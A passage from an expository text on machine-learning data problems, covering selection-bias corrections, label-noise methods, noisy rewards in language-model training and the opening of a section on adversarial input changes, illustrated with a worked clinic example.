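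### When the outcome affects consent

Suppose instead that 40% of the clinic's ill patients consent and 80% of well patients do, whether or not they carry the marker. The file now holds 1,120 carriers, 480 of them ill, and 6,240 others, 160 of them ill. A carrier's estimated risk is 42.9%, so the clinic refers nobody and misses all 1,600 ill patients.

If the clinic knows how many of its 10,000 patients carry the marker, it can calculate that 56% of carriers and 78% of others consented, and weight the records accordingly. The estimated prevalence then rises from 8.7% to 10.6%, still short of the true 16%. A carrier's estimated risk stays at 42.9% because all carriers' records get the same weight.

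Weighting patients by illness would work, because counting each ill patient 2.5 times and each well patient 1.25 times restores all the original numbers. But to calculate those weights from consent rates, the clinic would have to know how many of the missing patients are ill.

The clinic can correct for the missing patients if it can assume that consent depended on illness alone, which is the label shift assumption applied to missing people. The marker is then as common among ill patients in the file as among ill patients in general (75%), and the same holds for well patients (9.5%). Given those rates, the known 20% of all patients can carry the marker only if 16% of all patients are ill.

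But the same file and count of carriers also fit the opposite assumption, that consent depended on the marker alone. In that case, a carrier's true risk would be 42.9% and the true prevalence 10.6%. To choose between the two assumptions, the clinic needs evidence from outside the data, such as a survey of why patients refused.

If the clinic assumes nothing about the 880 carriers whose records it lacks, it can only calculate a range for a carrier's risk, from 24% if none of them is ill to 68% if all of them are. The 50% threshold for referral falls within that range, so the clinic cannot tell whether carriers should be referred.

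### Modelling the decision to take part

The economist James Heckman published a correction for this kind of selection in 1979. It was designed for numerical outcomes, such as wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have a job. The correction uses two equations:

- s = 1 if w·γ + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise
- y = f(x) + ε, observed only if s = 1

Here w contains the recorded features that affect inclusion, γ their coefficients, and u and ε everything unrecorded that affects inclusion and the outcome. Heckman assumed that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded influences that make people take part also tend to raise their outcomes. Among the people included, the average outcome is then

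E[y | x, w, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσ λ(w·γ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. It is largest for people who were unlikely to take part, at 2.06 for someone with a 5% chance and 0.11 for someone with a 95% chance. The reasoning is that people who took part against the odds must have had strong unrecorded reasons.

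In the two-step version, the designer first estimates each person's chance of inclusion, then adds λ as an extra feature when fitting the outcome. Leaving the λ term out of the final prediction gives f(x), the average outcome at x for the whole population. Like weighting, the first step needs features for the people who refused.

The method also needs an instrument, a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome. Without one, λ depends only on x, and only its assumed shape distinguishes the bias from the relationship the designer wants to learn. With an instrument, groups with the same x can have different chances of inclusion, and any difference in their average observed outcomes reveals the bias. A clinic could create an instrument by sending reminders to a random half of its patients. The randomised defaults in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's study of Facebook users could serve the same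 purpose.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) combined this correction with neural networks and compared it with importance weighting on simulated data. Each record's chance of inclusion was between about 5% and 95%, and about half the records went missing. Howe gave the weighted model each record's exact chance of inclusion, given its features and the instrument. Every model produced ranges that should have contained 90% of new outcomes. The table shows the share they actually contained where the chance of inclusion was 30% or less, with ρ at 0.9.

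| Method | Instrument available? | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Bias of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Exact importance weights | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Exact weights did worse than no correction because they gave the most influence to participants who had been unlikely to take part, whose outcomes were least typical of people with the same features. The last row is misleading on its own because, without an instrument, the jointly fitted networks' predictions differed so much that their ranges contained most outcomes, even though their average predictions were still badly biased.

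These results come from a single independent author, with eight runs per setting, and the simulated errors followed the normal distribution that the correction assumes. Howe also removed records from two real datasets, Californian house prices and wine ratings, in a way that depended partly on the outcome. The two-step correction again had the best-calibrated ranges in the under-represented regions, apart from a model trained on the complete data. Its advantage was smaller for wine, where the errors are not normally distributed.

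Howe then tried the method on published AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and no instrument is available. In 8 of 13 cases the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data cannot determine it.

Yes-or-no outcomes, such as ill or well, need a different version of the two equations. The economist William Greene developed one, but Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, found that it barely helped on their data. They observed that records without labels contribute nothing when Greene's method adjusts the classifier's coefficients. Their own method, BiasCorr, trains a model on the labelled records to predict the missing labels. It then fits Greene's equations to all the records, treating those with predicted labels as partly included in the sample.

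On US census records, a classifier trained only on the labelled part reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for Greene's method and 85.8% for the best version of BiasCorr. A logistic regression trained on all the true labels reached 86.6%. The gains on two smaller datasets were between two and three percentage points.

These tests provide little evidence about people who withhold data because of the outcome. Mai and colleagues hid labels using a cut-off on a recorded feature. In the census data, they kept labels only for people with more than 12 years of education. This breaks the assumption that everyone has some chance of inclusion, but inclusion still depended on a feature the designer could see. If ill patients refuse more often, the guessed labels will be wrong in the same direction as the data. In the clinic's file, a carrier's risk is 42.9%, so the first model would label all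 880 missing carriers healthy, although 720 of them are ill.

### Limits on how bad the error can be

A designer who cannot correct a model may still be able to calculate how badly it could perform. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive an upper bound on the average loss in a population that the designer has only partly observed. They divide the variables that affect inclusion into two sets. For the first, Ũ, the designer knows the full distribution in the target population, perhaps from a census. For the second, U*, the designer knows only the averages and variances there, although the training data record both sets. The bound is

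risk in use ≤ E[w(Ũ) × φ × ℓ(f(x), y) | s = 1]

The weight w(Ũ) is an ordinary importance weight, and the factor φ covers the remaining uncertainty. For each record, φ compares how common its combination of features and outcome is overall with how common it is in the U* group where it occurs most often. Suppose age is in Ũ and disability is in U*. Each record then counts as if everyone of that age belonged to whichever disability group makes such a record most likely. Because that group can differ from record to record, the bound can be higher than any real population would produce.

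The designer also has to work out which variables belong in U*. Liu and colleagues look for inclusion probabilities that make the weighted training data match the target population's known averages, then keep the variables that these probabilities clearly depend on.

They tested the bound on All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating selection among 255,612 participants. The bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. The next best method, weighting by the known variables alone, did so in 82%. This comparison favours the bound, because weighting is meant to estimate the loss, and an unbiased estimate will often fall below the true value. A better sign of the bound's usefulness is that it exceeded the true log loss by only 0.06 on average, and by no more than 0.17 in 95% of cases. For scale, a model that gives every patient a 50% risk has a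 log loss of 0.69.

Liu and colleagues also tested the bound on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a single US hospital, using All of Us as the target population. The bound came close to the true loss for models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. They could not check the result for deaths in hospital because All of Us lacked some of the variables. All of Us participants are volunteers, so even the two successful checks used a population of people who had consented to take part.

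The bound assumes that, once the designer accounts for Ũ and U*, inclusion has no further connection with the outcome. Neither the outcome nor anything missing from the training data can be one of those variables. If patients refuse to be included because they are ill, the true loss may exceed the bound. Very uneven selection and small samples can also make the bound too low.

*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, by Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), allows for unrecorded causes of selection, though it concerns the effects of treatments and not predictions. The square of the bias is at most

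S² × C_Y² × C_S²

S can be calculated from the data. C_Y measures how strongly the unrecorded cause affects the outcome, and C_S measures how strongly it affects inclusion. The researcher has to assume values for C_Y and C_S, using the influence of recorded variables as a possible guide. The clinic might ask whether an unrecorded reason for refusing could plausibly matter twice as much as age. The answer is a judgement, but others can see and dispute it. In a study of the US gender pay gap, Bjelac and colleagues concluded that only an implausibly strong unrecorded cause could overturn their result.

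### Asking people who refused

The most direct way to learn about missing people is to ask them for less. Chen, Hartmann and West (2022), in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction*, propose a method called DiPPS, in which people who declined to share their data report one randomised value instead. It works as follows:

1. The analyst divides the participants' records into K groups of similar people and sends the grouping model to everyone who declined.
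2. Each person's own device calculates how well that person fits each group. It then picks one group at random, favouring those that fit better, and reports only that group.
3. The analyst counts the reports, allows for the known randomness, and estimates how common each group is among people who declined.
4. The analyst weights the participants' records to match the whole population.

The device picks group k with probability proportional to exp(ερₖ/2), where ρₖ is the person's probability of belonging to that group. This satisfies local differential privacy, which applies the e^ε limit to each person's own report. Unlike DP-SGD, this method adds the randomness before any data reaches the analyst, who never holds the original data.

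DiPPS can in principle correct for selection on the outcome, because people who refuse often know their own outcomes. When illness halves the rate of consent, 2,640 of the clinic's patients refuse. Suppose all of them know whether they carry the marker and whether they are ill, and agree to report one of the four possible combinations. With ε = 1, each person reports the true combination with probability 35.5% and each of the other three with probability 21.5%. Each report therefore reveals very little about its sender, but the clinic can use all of them together to estimate a carrier's risk at about 60%, with a standard error of about six percentage points, so it would probably resume referrals.

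The measured gains are smaller. Chen and colleagues split four datasets into participants and people who declined, for example by treating everyone who defaulted on a credit card as having declined. At ε = 1, DiPPS brought the estimated data closer to the true data in every case. The distance fell from 0.811 to 0.531 for a survey of food purchases, but only from 0.519 to 0.467 for the credit card customers and from 0.313 to 0.302 for one set of weather records. For the credit card customers, the error in the estimated medians rose. Chen and colleagues say the improvement is often "only moderate" and suggest it may not always justify the effort.

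Whether the method respects a refusal depends on what the person refused. Someone who refused for fear of exposure may be willing to send one noisy value, and a second, narrower request lets them decide. Many missing people never refused anything, such as the Geneva patients who did not reply to the hospital's letter.

Others object to the use of their data even if nobody can identify them. They may not want to help a company or hospital learn about people like themselves, and differential privacy does not prevent this, since it is designed to allow learning about groups. A second request pressures them to reconsider, and software that sent the value automatically would override their decision. Even people who agree must understand what ε means and trust the software to use the promised value. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing the code that runs on people's devices so that others can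 check it.

Some people will also refuse the second request. Chen and colleagues leave this group out of their method and acknowledge that this will often cause bias. They expect the remaining bias to be smaller than before, but it may not be if the people who refuse twice are the ones most affected by the outcome. They describe one setting in which the group is empty, where a company that used to collect everyone's data now offers a private alternative but no option to share nothing.

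## Label noise and its corrections

Suppose all 10,000 of the clinic's patients let their records be used, but the doctors sometimes enter the wrong diagnosis. No patients are missing from the data, so there is no selection bias for importance weighting to correct. The damage to the model depends at least as much on which diagnoses are wrong as on how many.

### Kinds of label noise

Each row of the transition matrix T gives the probabilities of the recorded labels for one true class. The kinds of noise differ in what these probabilities depend on:

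- In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes.
- In class-conditional noise, the error rates depend on the true class and nothing else.
- In instance-dependent noise, they also depend on the features, so each x has its own matrix T(x).

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) consider instance-dependent noise the most realistic kind of label noise, because people mislabel ambiguous cases more often than easy ones.

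The table shows what each kind could do to the clinic's records.

| Errors | Wrong labels | Recorded risk, carriers | Recorded risk, others | Are carriers referred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 5% | Yes |
| Symmetric: 20% of all labels flipped | 2,000 | 56% | 23% | Yes |
| Class-conditional: 30% of ill patients recorded as healthy | 480 | 42% | 3.5% | No |
| Instance-dependent: 10% of ill carriers and 50% of other ill patients recorded as healthy | 320 | 54% | 2.5% | Yes |

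Let ρ₀ be the share of healthy patients whom the doctors record as ill, and ρ₁ the share of ill patients whom they record as healthy. If the true risk in a group is p, the recorded risk is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × p

Random flips pull every risk towards 50% but cannot push it past 50% if fewer than half the labels flip. The 2,000 random flips change none of the clinic's decisions, but only because its referral threshold is 50%. At a 20% threshold, the same flips would lead it to refer all 10,000 patients. Missed diagnoses pull every risk downwards, and at the 50% threshold, 480 of them are enough to stop all referrals and raise the clinic's mistakes from 1,200 to 1,600. An attacker who can alter labels would choose the more damaging pattern.

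If doctors miss 30% of ill patients, testing on the same records would lead the clinic to choose the worse model. A model that refers nobody would appear to be wrong for 11.2% of patients, and one that refers all carriers for 14.4%, but the true figures are 16% and 12%.

If the clinic knows the error rates, it can reverse the formula. With 20% of labels flipped, the true risk is (recorded risk − 0.2)/0.6, which turns 56% and 23% back into 60% and 5%. Dividing by 0.6 also multiplies the standard error by 1.67. If the 2,000 carriers are a sample of future patients, their noisy labels give an estimate about as precise as 700 correct labels would. If instead 30% of diagnoses are missed, the clinic divides the recorded risk by 0.7 and again recovers 60%.

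Instance-dependent noise is harder to reverse. In the last row of the table, doctors miss 20% of ill patients overall. A clinic that knew only this average would divide the observed rates by 0.8 and estimate the risks at 67.5% and 3.1%, making the marker look more informative than it is.

### When there is no true label

These corrections assume that each patient is in fact either ill or healthy and that the label may be wrong. For some labels, there is no such fact. One specialist may grade a photograph of a retina as mild disease and another as moderate, and a closer look may not show which grade is right, because the line between them is a convention.

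Islam and colleagues describe such cases with a label distribution, for example 70% mild and 30% moderate, based on how often different annotators or classifiers choose each label. A transition matrix would treat the 30% as errors, and correcting with it would make the model more certain than the specialists are. Asking several people to label the same records can help separate careless mistakes from disagreement about where one category ends and the next begins. The mistakes should become rarer when people have more time and information, but the disagreement may remain.

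Each carrier at the clinic is definitely ill or healthy, but the marker alone isn't enough to tell which. The 60% reflects that uncertainty, not noise or disagreement. Several of the methods below handle this kind of uncertainty poorly, because noisy labels can look just like it.

### Correcting the loss

Designers usually build the transition matrix into the loss, because most models have too many features to correct risks group by group. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published a correction of this kind for two classes in 2013, and Giorgio Patrini and colleagues published two general versions for neural networks in 2017.

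Backward correction changes the loss so that its average over the possible label errors equals the loss on the true label. With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss of a record is

1.33 × (loss on the recorded label) − 0.33 × (loss on the opposite label)

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. As a model becomes certain of the recorded label, its loss on the opposite label grows without limit, so the negative term makes the corrected loss fall without limit. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, leave backward correction out of their main analysis because the unbounded loss makes training unstable.

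Forward correction changes the prediction:

1. The model estimates the probability of each true class, p̂(x).
2. Multiplying by the matrix turns these into probabilities of each recorded label, Tᵀp̂(x).
3. Training compares the result with the recorded label, using the loss −log [Tᵀp̂(x)]ỹ.
4. In use, the model reports p̂(x) without the matrix.

At the clinic, if a model estimates a carrier's true risk as p, it predicts a recorded risk of 0.2 + 0.6p. The recorded risk is 56%, so the best fit is p = 60%. With enough data and the right matrix, the model with the lowest corrected loss is also the best model for clean labels.

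### Estimating the matrix

Designers who lack a set of trusted labels must estimate the matrix from the noisy data. The usual method uses anchor points, which are records that certainly belong to one class. For a patient who is certainly ill, the probability that the doctors record them as healthy is the miss rate. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Designers train a model to predict the recorded labels, then treat the record with the highest predicted probability for each class as that class's anchor. The model's predicted probabilities for the anchor become that class's row of the matrix.

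The clinic has no anchors. When doctors miss 30% of ill patients, the highest recorded risk is the carriers' 42%. The method would treat carriers as certainly ill and so estimate that doctors miss 58% of cases. It would also treat everyone else as certainly healthy. Correcting with the resulting matrix gives carriers a risk of 100% and everyone else 0%.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the true risk, because a recorded risk of 42% is consistent both with a true risk of 60% and a miss rate of 30%, and with a true risk of 42% and no missed cases. It is also very close to the 42.9% that the clinic saw when ill patients withheld consent. The clinic can estimate the true risk by re-examining a random sample of the carriers recorded as healthy. Of these 1,160 carriers, 360 are ill, so a sample of 100 would contain about 31 ill patients. Adding 31% of the 58% recorded as healthy to the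 42% recorded as ill gives 60%, without any assumption about the pattern of errors.

Even where anchors exist, the method needs accurate estimates of probabilities at individual points, which are hard to get when records have many features. De Juan and colleagues cite a result that the best possible error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of records, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With d = 10 and α = 1, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many records.

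Their own method uses groups instead of points. For each class, it selects at least a set share of the records, choosing those most likely to carry that class's label, and counts the recorded labels among them. The error for class j is, with high probability, at most

C × (R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

R is the lowest share of records from other classes possible in a group of the required size, and ε is how far the selected group falls short of the best one. m is the number of records selected, K is the number of classes and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C is 2 divided by the margin by which true members of the class are more likely to get its label than members of any other class. The last term shrinks with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many records.

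In tests on letters and handwritten digits, the method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor method's error levelled off. The method still needs groups made up almost entirely of one class. The best group of ill patients at the clinic is 40% healthy, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The method also assumes class-conditional noise, and de Juan and colleagues warn that it may struggle with small classes.

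### Losses that tolerate errors

Robust losses avoid the matrix altogether. Suppose that, for any prediction, a loss adds up to the same constant C over all K possible labels:

Σₖ ℓ(f(x), k) = C

If a share η of labels is wrong at random, the average noisy loss is then

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (average clean loss) + ηC/(K − 1)

If η is below (K − 1)/K, the model that minimises one also minimises the other, and the designer doesn't need to know η.

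The mean absolute error, which is proportional to 1 minus the probability given to the label, has this property, but cross-entropy does not. If a model gives a recorded label a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and it keeps growing as the probability falls. In contrast, 1 minus the probability never exceeds 1, so a few wrong labels have less influence. However, the mean absolute error also does little to make the model learn difficult records. Common compromises, such as symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), mix the two kinds of behaviour.

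The guarantee covers only symmetric noise and the choice of class, but the clinic has asymmetric noise and needs accurate risk estimates. Even with clean labels, training with mean absolute error would push the carriers' estimated risk to 100%, because most carriers are ill. With 30% of cases missed, most carriers are recorded as healthy, so the same loss would push the estimate to 0%.

### Choosing which records to trust

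Large neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many records before they memorise individual exceptions. Early in training, a mislabelled record usually has a high loss because its label contradicts the pattern. The loss falls later, as the network memorises the label.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) show the effect in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They trained a network on microscope images of nine kinds of tissue, with 50% symmetric label noise. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images reached 93.8%, then fell to 52.3% by the end of training.

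Co-teaching, which Bo Han, Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes use of the early stage:

1. Two networks with different starting values compute the loss of every record in a batch.
2. Each selects the records with the smallest losses. The share it keeps depends on the noise rate, which the designer supplies.
3. Each network trains on the records that the other selected.

The exchange helps because the networks make different mistakes, so a wrong label that one has started to memorise may still have a high loss under the other. DivideMix, a later method, uses the losses to estimate which labels are probably wrong. It keeps those records but replaces their labels with the networks' predictions.

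Confident learning, developed by Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang, is a way to find errors in a dataset before training the final model:

1. Cross-validation gives each record predicted probabilities from a model that has not seen it.
2. For each class, the threshold is the average probability that the model gives that class among records with its label.
3. If a record's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold, the method counts it as a likely error.
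4. The counts provide an estimate of how often each class receives each label, along with a list of suspect records to check or remove.

These methods assume that the features nearly determine the true label, which is reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks but wrong for the clinic. Suppose doctors miss 30% of cases and the clinic drops the 480 records with the largest losses. It would drop the records of 280 non-carriers and 200 carriers, all correctly recorded as ill. The carriers' estimated risk would fall from 42% to 36%.

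Confident learning would mark 1,440 records as suspect, of which 360 are real errors. This list is much more useful for choosing which patients to re-examine than for choosing which records to delete. If the clinic deleted all 1,440 records, every remaining carrier would be ill and every remaining non-carrier healthy, so the estimated risks would become 100% and 0%. If it re-examined those patients instead, it would correct 360 of the 480 errors and restore the carriers' estimated risk to exactly 60%.

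### Why the right matrix may not be enough

Matrix methods have a stronger theoretical guarantee than record selection but often do worse in practice. Researchers usually blamed this on errors in the estimated matrix. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, using forward correction with the exact matrix that had created the noise. The correction improved accuracy at first, but as training continued, accuracy fell to that of a network with no correction.

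The cause is memorisation. The guarantee applies to the average loss over the whole population, but a large network can fit each training record separately. If 20% of labels are flipped and the network gives a patient probability p of being ill, the predicted probability of the label "ill" is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest when p = 1. When the network can fit p to a single record with that label, training therefore pushes p towards 1, just as it would without the correction. The clinic's model again avoids this, because one value of p must fit both the 56% of carriers with one label and the 44% with the other.

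Forward correction slows the process. Ordinary training pulls the prediction towards 100%. With the correction, a network that gives this patient a 50% risk is pulled only towards 80%, the chance that the label is right given the matrix and the network's current estimate. The target rises with the estimate, reaching 97% when the estimate is 90%, so the correction weakens as the network memorises the label.

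Feng and colleagues also prove that a noisy label carries less information than a clean one, whichever correction is used. When they gave each image up to ten noisy labels instead of one, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily and approached that of training on only the correctly labelled records. Repeated labels make memorisation less harmful because an image's labels are no longer all wrong in the same way.

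Another remedy is to restrict what the network can memorise. Feng and colleagues froze a network that had learned general image features without labels, and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. They combined forward correction with mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
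|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| Forward correction, frozen features, mixup | 88.1% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 76.0% |

The frozen network did best at the highest noise rate, but its fixed features limited its accuracy when most labels were right. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, it reached 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 74.8% for DivideMix.

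### Results on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods on seven medical datasets. To imitate human mistakes, they trained a network on clean labels, then gave some images wrong labels that were plausible according to its predictions. The table shows results on the tissue images with an average label error rate of 50%. The middle column gives test accuracy when the designer stops training at the point that scores best on a validation set with noisy labels.

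| Method | Best point in training | Chosen by noisy validation | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| VolMinNet (estimated matrix) | 77.2% | 72.2% | 54.0% |
| SCE (robust loss) | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| DivideMix | 92.3% | 88.4% | 82.4% |

Ma and colleagues rank the methods by accuracy at the end of training and conclude that robust losses work only at low noise rates. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because with early stopping SCE would have slightly outperformed Co-teaching, even though the validation labels were noisy too. But early stopping did not close the gap on images of blood cells, where SCE reached 76.2% and Co-teaching 88.7% at the same noise rate.

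The matrix method did poorly partly because it assumes class-conditional noise. Ma and colleagues gave co-teaching the noise rate, which few designers know. It still did worse than ordinary training on skin lesions at 20% noise (73.1% against 80.0% at the end of training), partly because it discarded correctly labelled records from some rare classes. At 90% noise, every method's performance collapsed.

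The benchmark includes naturally occurring errors in labels from community health workers and in labels that software extracted from X-ray reports. On these datasets, SCE and CDR, another method that limits memorisation, had the highest average accuracy. Performance on artificial noise was therefore a poor guide to which method would do best on real noise.

Islam and colleagues found a similar problem when they blurred or otherwise degraded photographs and took the labels from classifiers that had seen only the degraded versions. At noise rates of about 10% and 20%, Co-teaching and DivideMix scored much as they did on an older benchmark, whose labels came from unreliable classifiers shown clean images. At higher rates, the new benchmark exposed failures that the older one did not, even with a similar share of wrong labels. The errors often clustered in one class. For instance, blurred images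 tended to be labelled as cats, and images with heavy pixel noise as frogs.

### Noise added for privacy

Privacy can also be a reason to add label noise deliberately. Label differential privacy applies the e^ε limit from differential privacy to each person's label while leaving the features unprotected. The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. For a yes-or-no label, each person reports the opposite of the truth with probability

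1/(1 + e^ε)

The symmetric noise in the clinic example, which flips 20% of labels, corresponds to ε ≈ 1.39. An ill patient is then four times as likely as a healthy one to be reported as "ill". For a carrier, a report of "ill" raises the probability of illness from 60% to 86%, and a report of "healthy" lowers it to 27%.

Because the clinic chooses the flip rate, it knows the transition matrix exactly and can recover the overall risks. The correction multiplies the standard error by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). That factor is 1.67 at ε = 1.39, about 4 at ε = 0.5 and about 20 at ε = 0.1, so strong privacy requires very many patients.

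Knowing the rate of random flips doesn't correct errors that were already in the labels. If the doctors had already missed 30% of cases, reversing the flips would only restore the recorded 42%. A large network trained on randomised labels can also still memorise them, as Feng and colleagues found when forward correction collapsed even with the exact matrix.

### Wrong rewards for language models

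Noise also affects training that uses rewards instead of labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and a program called a verifier scores each one. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation)

Training reinforces an answer only if it scores better than the others in its group. Verifiers make mistakes, for example by rejecting a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. Two papers published a month apart in 2026 appear to disagree about how much these mistakes matter.

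*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a claim that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers. A model trained on these scored 8.5–10.0% lower across competition benchmarks than one trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even with 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%.

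They then tested the effect of human errors. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 sampled database questions. Five models trained on the original sample scored 5.7–12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers with probability p. Without noise, the model's average score was 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of this with p up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

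The most important difference is whether the errors persist. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up in training. Reversing a whole group's results changes the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 20% this factor is 0.6, the same as in the clinic's correction. The average advantage is smaller but keeps the correct sign, and the errors tend to cancel out over repeated draws.

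Errors from a wrong answer key don't cancel out, because every correct answer to the problem is rejected and the same wrong answer is rewarded each time. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong answers from the model they were training, which already tended to produce them. The model earned 149% more reward with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, and it gained little by trying other answers.

Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the trained model's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.900 with the real tests. This fits the idea that persistent errors explain the gap between the two papers, but they ran the experiment only once per judge, and the judges differed in error rate as well as in the kind of errors they made.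 The two papers also used different tasks, models and noise rates, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. At low noise rates their results are close, and the measurements disagree less than the titles suggest.

Transition matrix methods can correct rewards as well as labels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each reward r with (r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), where ρ₀ is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ₁ the rate at which it rejects right ones. This is the same formula that corrected the clinic's risks. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the correction exactly, so they skip that step and apply the correction after the point where the step would normally occur. Their forward version needs only ρ₁, which they estimate by having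 a small language model recheck some rejected answers.

With real verifier errors, the forward correction raised one model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6% to 33.7%, and a larger model's from 41.1% to 43.1%. It also worked when error rates depended on the format of the answer. But Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit from the forward correction when they used the true noise rates. The type of error may again explain the difference. A verifier that wrongly rejects certain formats still accepts some correct answers to a problem. When the answer key is wrong, all correct answers are rejected, and adjusting the size of the rewards cannot reveal which answer was right.

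Language models also learn from human preferences between pairs of answers. If annotators choose the wrong answer at a known random rate, backward correction applies to each pair as it does to the clinic's diagnoses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish such errors from uncertainty, where the probability of choosing an answer depends on how much better it is than the other. They prove that, with enough data and clearly separated preferences, ordinary training can tolerate random error rates approaching 50%. When two answers are almost equally good, annotators will split nearly evenly even if nobody makes a mistake. A correction that assumes one true preference would then train the model to favour one answer when people have almost no preference.

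## Small input changes chosen to cause errors

A model trained on complete, correctly labelled records from the right population can still fail when someone alters its inputs. Suppose the clinic's blood test gives a numerical reading, and patients with a reading of 10 or more count as having the marker. Of the 2,000 carriers, 300 have readings between 10 and 11, and 180 of those are ill. An attacker who can lower any reading by up to 1 unit can make the model miss these 180 patients, raising its mistakes from 1,200 to 1,380. The same model still makes 1,200 mistakes on unaltered records, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the weakness.

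### What the attacker can change and know

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the system. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the first two as a set S of allowed changes to each input. A claim that a model is robust means little until the designer has specified S.

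For images and other numerical inputs, S usually contains every change δ whose size is at most a budget ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). Researchers measure size in several ways:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.
- The ℓ2 norm is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every feature slightly, while an ℓ1 budget lets the attacker put the whole change into one feature. An ℓ2 budget falls in between. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, equal to one pixel's full brightness range of 0 to 255, could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

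An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who have the whole model, attackers who can send it inputs and see its scores, and attackers who see only its final answers. Someone without access to the model can also alter inputs to fool a similar one, and those inputs often fool the target model too.

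### Why chosen changes do more than random ones

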